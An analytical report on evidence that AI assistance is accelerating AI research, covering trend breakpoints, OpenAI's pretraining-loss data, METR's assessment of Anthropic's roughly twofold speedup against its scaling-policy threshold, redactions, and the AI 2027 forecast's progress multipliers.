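Allowing for a sudden jump can also change the estimated rate of progress. METR found that capabilities progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, which lowered the estimated speedup after the jump to 1.63x.

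The choice of breakpoint, the date when one trend ends and the next begins, can matter as much. In Epoch AI's frontier data, the best ECI score rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The table compares two ways of splitting that period, each at a different model, and joins the scores at the ends of each part with a straight line.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speedup |
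|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 10.9 | 20.2 | 1.9x |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 1.4x |
| Gemini 3 Pro, if its true score was 154 instead of 153.1 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 1.05x |

Moving the breakpoint by six weeks removes half of the apparent acceleration. Raising one score by a point, well within its confidence interval, removes almost all of the rest. A regression on every model would be steadier than these two-point lines, but a lab that releases a few major models a year has little data for one. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated a speedup of 1.86x on its internal index with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 4.28x with a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the next major model.

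### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026 to make the result less dependent on the choice of one. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

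Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described those three measures overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate or show whether progress is still speeding up.

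WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that its WeirdML results cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

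In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model between those dates, in September. Lewis cautions that both measures might show an acceleration because of a shared flaw, since people design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do.

Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused much of this acceleration, so a later acceleration would not by itself show that the progress multiplier is high.

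### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published on November 22, 2026, tracks progress by a different measure, how well the company's base models predict unseen text. Base models have been through pretraining but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction explains much of the progress in AI, and that developers should use prediction as a shared measure for safety standards.

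*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." A model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average loss over all tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A pretraining loss of 0.69 means the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 50%.

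GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (an average probability of 37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be.

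Two days later, METR published an analysis of the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's full range is roughly 4x to 10x, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

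#### Why this is not a sevenfold multiplier

The sevenfold ratio is so high partly because the earlier trend was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, however, loss fell by about 0.08 in at most a year, and the pace in 2026 is at most about twice that. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much the sevenfold figure depends on a slow period at one company.

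In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that its earlier models had left untapped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If the hypothesis is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

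Loss also falls when a company trains larger models on more data, but the progress multiplier excludes the effect of faster compute growth. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, scale would explain the improvement. If their losses were well below that curve, better methods or data would have to explain it. Even that chart would not show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements.

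The choice of test data can also exaggerate algorithmic progress. If a company adds more code to its training data, its models will probably get better at predicting the company's own code, even if they improve little at anything else. Better data counts as algorithmic progress, but testing on that code would overstate the improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used ten benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text for a similar reason, since its models had learned from different data. It found that, in small models, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs.

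Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges it had little unseen text to test on.

Loss could also understate the acceleration, because some text is impossible to predict and part of the loss will always remain. If that part were 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.81 would remove 24% of the avoidable loss, and going from 0.81 to 0.71 would remove 32% of what was left. The second step would normally take a larger increase in effective compute. Loss falling seven times as fast could therefore reflect effective compute growing more than seven times as fast, before any correction for OpenAI's slow period or larger training runs.

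The best check is to look for the same break in other measures. If algorithms supplied two thirds of progress, a multiplier of 7 would make overall progress five times as fast, which should be obvious on a capabilities index. But Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in early 2026 on either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. This is strong evidence against a sevenfold multiplier, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

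In a note on December 5, METR researchers suggested that the discrepancy arises because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem. That skill can raise benchmark scores without lowering pretraining loss, and OpenAI's models have relied on the skill and on lower pretraining loss to different degrees over time. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

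### Anthropic's loss and Kaplan's objections

Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but had reservations about the measure. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That contrast supports the view that OpenAI's earlier difficulties account for much of the sevenfold ratio.

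The companies tested their models on different text, so their losses are not directly comparable. Their losses per token would not be comparable even on the same text, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Researchers can correct for the difference in tokens by comparing the total loss or the loss per character.

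Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports his observation that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI but hardly changed loss. A company could therefore speed up greatly without its loss curve showing it.

His other concerns are about using loss as a limit on AI development, as Pachocki proposed. Two of them, as Lorica summarises them, are that labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the time before the next limit finding better training methods. In that case, a curve kept flat by the limit would not show the continuing algorithmic progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a lab could easily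 make loss worse without much harm to the capabilities it cares about.

### Rival explanations for an acceleration

AI assistance is one of several possible causes of faster progress. Each would leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Models improve faster over time, but no more than usual for the compute they use |
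| A new training method | Each company speeds up when it adopts the method, mostly on tasks that suit it |
| A one-off jump in model size | Scores jump with the first larger model, then rise at the old rate |
| Catching up after a setback | Progress slows again once the company is back on its earlier path |
| More research staff | Progress speeds up gradually, some months after hiring does |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise on familiar tests but not on new tests or real work |
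| AI assistance | Progress speeds up some months after researchers start using strong AI, and keeps speeding up as the AI improves |

The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because some methods, like the transformer, work better in larger training runs. A company that adopts such a method and then scales up will record most of the gain later, without any new discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which would keep the error from this delay small, and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

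The first results for Mythos Preview are consistent with a jump in model size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the model made about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. But it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line. Todd thought a fluke, a lab catching up, or an unusually large increase in compute was more likely than a feedback loop. He argued that the speedup from AI was too small to explain the jump, since researchers working 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

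Later models have made a one-time jump alone less plausible. dprkay accepts that METR's data from October rule it out, but finds that a jump combined with a 1.63x steeper slope fits quite well. dprkay's best guess is that progress at Anthropic was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. That would fit AI assistance, which should grow over time, better than a single change in method. But with so few models and such wide error bars, dprkay also thinks the pattern could be noise.

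Reinforcement learning is the strongest rival explanation for the acceleration, because it explains why OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. It would also explain why Epoch AI found an acceleration in mathematics and programming but no sign of one on WeirdML, and why o3 scored so much higher than GPT-4o with about the same loss. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, just as coding agents were becoming useful, so its timing doesn't show which was the cause. Future progress may be better evidence. According to dprkay, reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that its share may not be able to double again. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration by taking a growing share, that source of progress should soon weaken.

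Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater research effort. That part would have happened without AI assistance, so attributing it to AI would overstate the multiplier. AI assistance can still add to the gains from a new method if agents are especially good at the engineering it requires.

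Hiring could also contribute. In their post, dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as an important factor. But labs were also hiring quickly before the acceleration, so hiring explains the faster pace only if it sped up or brought in unusually good people.

Tuning models to benchmarks would make their scores accelerate more than their real capabilities. Naam found that the length of real tasks that agents could complete reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Data from Google showed a similarly large gap between benchmarks and real work. Some of that gap may exist even without deliberate tuning, because benchmarks favor clear-cut problems. Benchmarks can also hide an acceleration.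 If people keep designing new ones just beyond what current models can do, dprkay suggests, an index of benchmarks may tend to produce straight lines however fast the models are improving.

### Which generation of AI to credit

Researchers build each new model with the help of older ones, so when AI assistance causes an acceleration, the model that first shows it is not the one that caused it. In April, Anthropic used this point to argue that the steeper slope on its index was no reason for concern about Mythos Preview. Even if AI had been responsible, it said, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing." Anthropic had also interviewed the people behind the model's improvements and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI.

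Greenblatt replied in a footnote to his Redwood Research post that this reasoning is backwards. If the weaker models available before Mythos Preview had already sped up progress a great deal, Mythos Preview should speed it up even more. For example, if Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, the steeper slope would be evidence of a 1.5 multiplier for those models, and the expected multiplier for Mythos Preview should be higher. He called the reasoning a minor to moderate problem with the system card.

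Anthropic was right about which models an early acceleration would point to, but Greenblatt's point matters more for safety because the decision was about what the new model would do next. However, his reply depends on AI having contributed to the gains. If they came from people alone, as Anthropic's interviews suggested, the slope does not show how much either generation of AI speeds up research. Anthropic kept the details of the advance confidential, so outsiders could not check its account.

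The delay also means that estimates from capability trends lag behind the labs' current use of AI. dprkay guesses that a better research tool takes three to six months to affect pretraining, longer than it takes to affect later stages of training. On that timescale, models released in the autumn of 2026 reflect AI assistance from the spring or early summer, and the labs' researchers had moved on to stronger tools by the time anyone could measure the result.

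## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the twofold threshold

Outsiders usually don't see a model until its release, when the developer's researchers may already have worked with it for some time, and a few models are never released. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR data on its unreleased models, so METR could judge the company's pace of progress from newer evidence than public benchmark scores. That pace matters for safety policy because Anthropic has set a threshold for it.

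### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The version that took effect on July 8 lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, including the ability to automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in sensitive fields. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, where it thinks AI is probably strongest and where faster progress could quickly bring other dangerous capabilities.

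Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. They would also meet it if AI progress accelerated dramatically, which requires two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect, and at double the fastest extended rate it has observed, without significant help from AI. An extended rate covers at least three generations of models.
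- It is plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or a general rise in productivity, so that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to overall progress, not to the progress multiplier. Anthropic gives an example in which compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of ninefold growth into one, for 81-fold growth a year. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress in one. The company could also reach 81-fold by expanding its compute 27-fold while algorithms kept improving threefold. The first condition would hold, but the second would fail because the doubling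 would come from extra chips.

Some of the wording makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic doesn't have to observe a doubling if it expects one, the new pace doesn't have to last for any set time, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the new pace is compared with the fastest earlier stretch, which may be well above the average. Suppose Anthropic's scores on some index rose by 15 points a year on average before AI helped much, and by 18 points a year during the best three generations. A rise of 30 points a year would be double the average but only 1.67 times the best stretch, so it would fall short of the 36 points a year needed to meet the first condition.

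Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop developing AI. Its plans for models at this level include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, systematically testing its models' alignment, and writing risk reports for outside experts to review. Anthropic also recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unless its competitors do too.

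### Anthropic's own estimates since April

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic still put the progress multiplier below 2 and thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, after the threshold for automated AI research was revised. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that an unreleased model appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public one, and that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would have without AI.

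*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version METR read, in which Anthropic was less certain. The public wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

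Anthropic's autumn system cards gave further estimates. Mowshowitz reports a speedup of at least 1.5x in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in the card for a smaller Haiku model. These are lower than the private August figure, but they don't show that progress had slowed, because "at least 1.5x" is a floor.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, which Cotra quoted in early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. About seven months earlier, the company had considered a doubling remote.

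### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published their assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for running Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

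METR also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could put a model the public never saw on the same timeline as the others.

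METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of their performance. But METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions. This was an improvement on its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 two months earlier, when Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. For that earlier evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and also ran a few tests of its own.

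Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

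Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, whose conversion from labor to progress others have used, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. This makes it less likely that METR reached its conclusion by reading its own expectations into ambiguous data.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company can also calculate for unreleased models. METR's best estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15.

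The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

One of those assumptions is how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose that a new model passes ten hard tasks that its predecessor failed. If the ten vary widely in difficulty, the model must have improved a lot, but if they are all about equally hard, a small improvement could be enough to pass them all. The test results don't show which is the case, so the analyst has to assume a distribution. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

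The estimate also drops to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations. If the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, the company progressed faster before October 2025 than the AECI suggests and has accelerated less since, which favors 1.4x. If Anthropic instead tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, a scale that includes the competitors' models could understate its recent gains, which favors 1.9x. Tests that no developer could have trained for would help decide between them.

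#### Other lines through the same points

METR was allowed to publish its chart of AECI scores, so other people could fit their own trends to it. One of them, dprkay, drew a one-time jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Because a better research tool takes time to improve later models, dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which made it 1.69 times the old one.

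| Analysis of the AECI | Recent rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4x |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63x after the jump |
| dprkay, with a ten-week delay | 1.69x after the delay |

dprkay's lower slopes don't contradict METR's 1.9x as sharply as the table suggests, because a jump also counts as progress. If Anthropic had spent nine months at 1.5x and three at 2x, roughly as dprkay suspects, it would have made about 1.6 years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR's figure of 1.9 leaves just under 0.3 years, or about 4 points on the index, for a jump to explain. Todd had calculated that Mythos Preview made six months' worth of progress in two months, a gain of four extra months, which is about 5 points. The two accounts therefore agree fairly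 well about how far Anthropic's models have come, but they disagree about the shape of the path. The shape matters for forecasts, since a jump does not repeat every year.

A third version leaves out the Mythos models. On dprkay's chart, the smaller models then improve by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long. If Mythos models had a lead of 5 points, the smaller ones would catch up within about eight to ten months. dprkay attributes the faster growth to Anthropic now being able to train its smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones. If so, some of the fastest growth on the chart is temporary.

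The chart may also contain fewer independent data points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair came from one pretraining run. The models in each pair differ by less than 2 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

#### What the unreleased models add

nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's trend also became about twice as steep in late 2025 on Epoch AI's public index, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. But Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos rather than a lasting acceleration. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and says the newest ones raised the estimate from the 1.7x in the Haiku card to METR's 1.9x.

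So the extra points matter most for judging whether the faster pace has continued. They are also the points outsiders can't check, because only Anthropic can run the models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

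METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress and don't speed up, compute has to grow four times as fast to double the overall rate. For a company whose training compute had been growing fivefold a year, that means growing about 600-fold in a year (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). Growth that large would be obvious in the records METR saw.

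Compute may still have helped in other ways, since METR's statement is about training runs and Tadepalli argued that faster researchers would also get more compute for experiments. dprkay also wonders whether METR meant only the steeper slope or the jump at Mythos as well. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out later. If a larger training run does not explain the difference, Mythos Preview must have been on the usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the training compute of both models.

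In interviews, researchers gave different explanations. One said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored an explanation that appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, though Brinsa notes that METR's account is still mostly about AI helping people. METR treated staff reports of being 12 times as fast, which came from emoji votes in Slack polls, as very loose evidence.

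#### From the assessment to a multiplier

Converting METR's figures into a progress multiplier requires removing the contribution of compute and the acceleration that would have happened without AI. The table assumes that algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress, that growth in training compute has not changed, and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall progress relative to the past | Algorithmic progress with AI | Algorithmic progress without AI | Progress multiplier |
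|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x | 1.09x | 1.3 |
| 2x | 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.9 |
| 3x | 4x | 1.6x | 2.5 |

In the middle row, AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 times the old rate, so overall progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. Algorithms would then have improved 1.3 times as fast as before instead of 2.5 times, which means AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.9 (2.5 ÷ 1.3).

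The multiplier depends heavily on the share attributed to AI. If that share were 50% instead of 80%, the multiplier in the middle row would be only about 1.4. The 80% figure is METR's subjective estimate, so a multiplier of 1.9 is no more certain than that figure. Outsiders also know less about this share than about any other figure in the assessment.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but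 warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version, notes that the redacted material includes a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration, as well as METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. The published index at least roughly supports the conclusion that progress accelerated, but readers have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. METR acknowledged that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

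The redacted evidence may have persuaded most of METR's team without being decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz, however, believes that METR implied the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence, and that the index is only the part of the case METR could show.

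Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details have commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. This is a reasonable concern if the evidence includes specific training methods. It is harder to see how a rival would benefit from some coarser facts, such as whether hiring had sped up or what share of the improvement came from pretraining. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting in exchange for the assessment, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

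Without the redacted material, outsiders can still redraw the AECI trend, as dprkay did, and compare it with public indexes. If AI is driving most of the acceleration, the models Anthropic releases in 2027 should stay on the steeper line rather than fall back towards the old rate. Outsiders can check this too, but it takes several releases to tell the difference.

### METR's review of the August report

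On the same day, METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had criticized the February report for relying on a small staff survey. This time, it could compare the public claims with the private version of the report and much other confidential data.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

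According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." A company progressing at 1.97 times its old rate would take about a year and five and a half days to make what used to be two years' worth of progress. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely, so an estimate of 1.97 is no evidence that Anthropic was below the threshold. A reader of the public report would have had no reason to suspect that the estimate was so close to two.

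Anthropic could reply that 1.97 was only one indicator and that it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. That would justify saying the threshold had probably not been crossed, but not leaving out the company's own statement, in the private version, that a crossing was plausible.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra believes the threshold has been met. On her reading of the assessment and the policy, both conditions are satisfied because capabilities progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. She stresses that such a doubling requires a labor speedup much larger than twofold, and she calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

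Anthropic has not said that it has met the threshold. In its share filing, it told investors that it might do so imminently, which implies that it had not yet. After METR published, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he found it hard to say exactly how much. In the remarks that AP reported, he did not dispute the estimate of about 2x.

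The condition about causes is the easier one to judge. It requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and evaluators who saw the internal data think AI explains most of it. Anthropic may instead be benefiting late from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, but a large contribution from AI would be implausible only if that explanation were almost certainly right.

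The speed condition is much less clear, partly because METR did not measure exactly what the policy requires. The threshold refers to the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI, but METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the fastest three generations had improved 20% faster than the average for METR's period, 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x.

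The policy also requires double the rate Anthropic "would expect". If that means the rate it would expect today without AI, the threshold is even higher. METR's central figures imply that other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level. Twice the old rate is then only 1.67 times the rate without AI, and doubling the rate without AI would require 2.4 times the old rate. Cotra's summary of the policy mentions only the comparison with the past, which is the more natural test for an outsider because the rate without AI can only be estimated.

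The threshold covers aggregate capabilities, but METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica doubts how far it applies to more complex real-world work. Suppose progress is twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but only 1.2 times as fast on messier ones. If the two kinds of task count equally, aggregate progress is 1.6 times as fast. Messy tasks may deserve more weight, because a company can't hand its research over to AI until AI does them well. But nobody has an index of messy tasks with enough history to show a trend.

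These points suggest a figure below 2, but others suggest a higher one. METR's 1.9x is an average over a year, so if progress sped up during that year, as dprkay suspects, the pace in October was higher than the average. The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen, and METR found nothing obvious that would stop the acceleration from continuing. If Anthropic expects to reach double the old pace with its next model, it arguably meets the condition already.

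On the published evidence, Anthropic is so close to the twofold threshold that whether it has crossed it depends on the choice of baseline. Estimates from the index alone range from 1.1x to 2.9x, so more careful analysis of the same scores is unlikely to settle the question. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. For example, it could commit to certain safeguards once its central estimate passes 1.5x, which would give it time to act before a doubling that it might recognize only in hindsight.

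## The multiplier in AI 2027 and later forecasts

If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice its old pace, the company would reach any given level of AI in half the time. Some forecasters expect a much larger speedup because they think the multiplier will keep rising as AI takes over more of the research. *AI 2027* is the best-known forecast of this kind, and its authors have revised their expectations several times since publishing it.

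### From human years to calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the last part of the scenario in two steps. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which rises between milestones because the AI systems doing the research keep improving. There are four milestones:

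- A **superhuman coder** does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** has the same advantages in speed and numbers, but matches the best human at all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median at the company.
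- An **artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
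| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The first step would take people alone about four years. Over this step, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. If it grows by the same percentage with each human year of progress, it goes from 5 to 7.5, 11, 17 and 25. The four human years of progress then take 2, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, just under five months in total, compared with almost ten if the multiplier had stayed at 5. The published median is slightly shorter because Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. The same calculation reproduces their medians for the other two steps.

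The four-year estimate combines several possibilities. The missing skills might require only new training tasks, which would take people about two years to build. If those tasks needed much more compute, or if the obstacle were a scientific problem, gaining the skills would take about five years.

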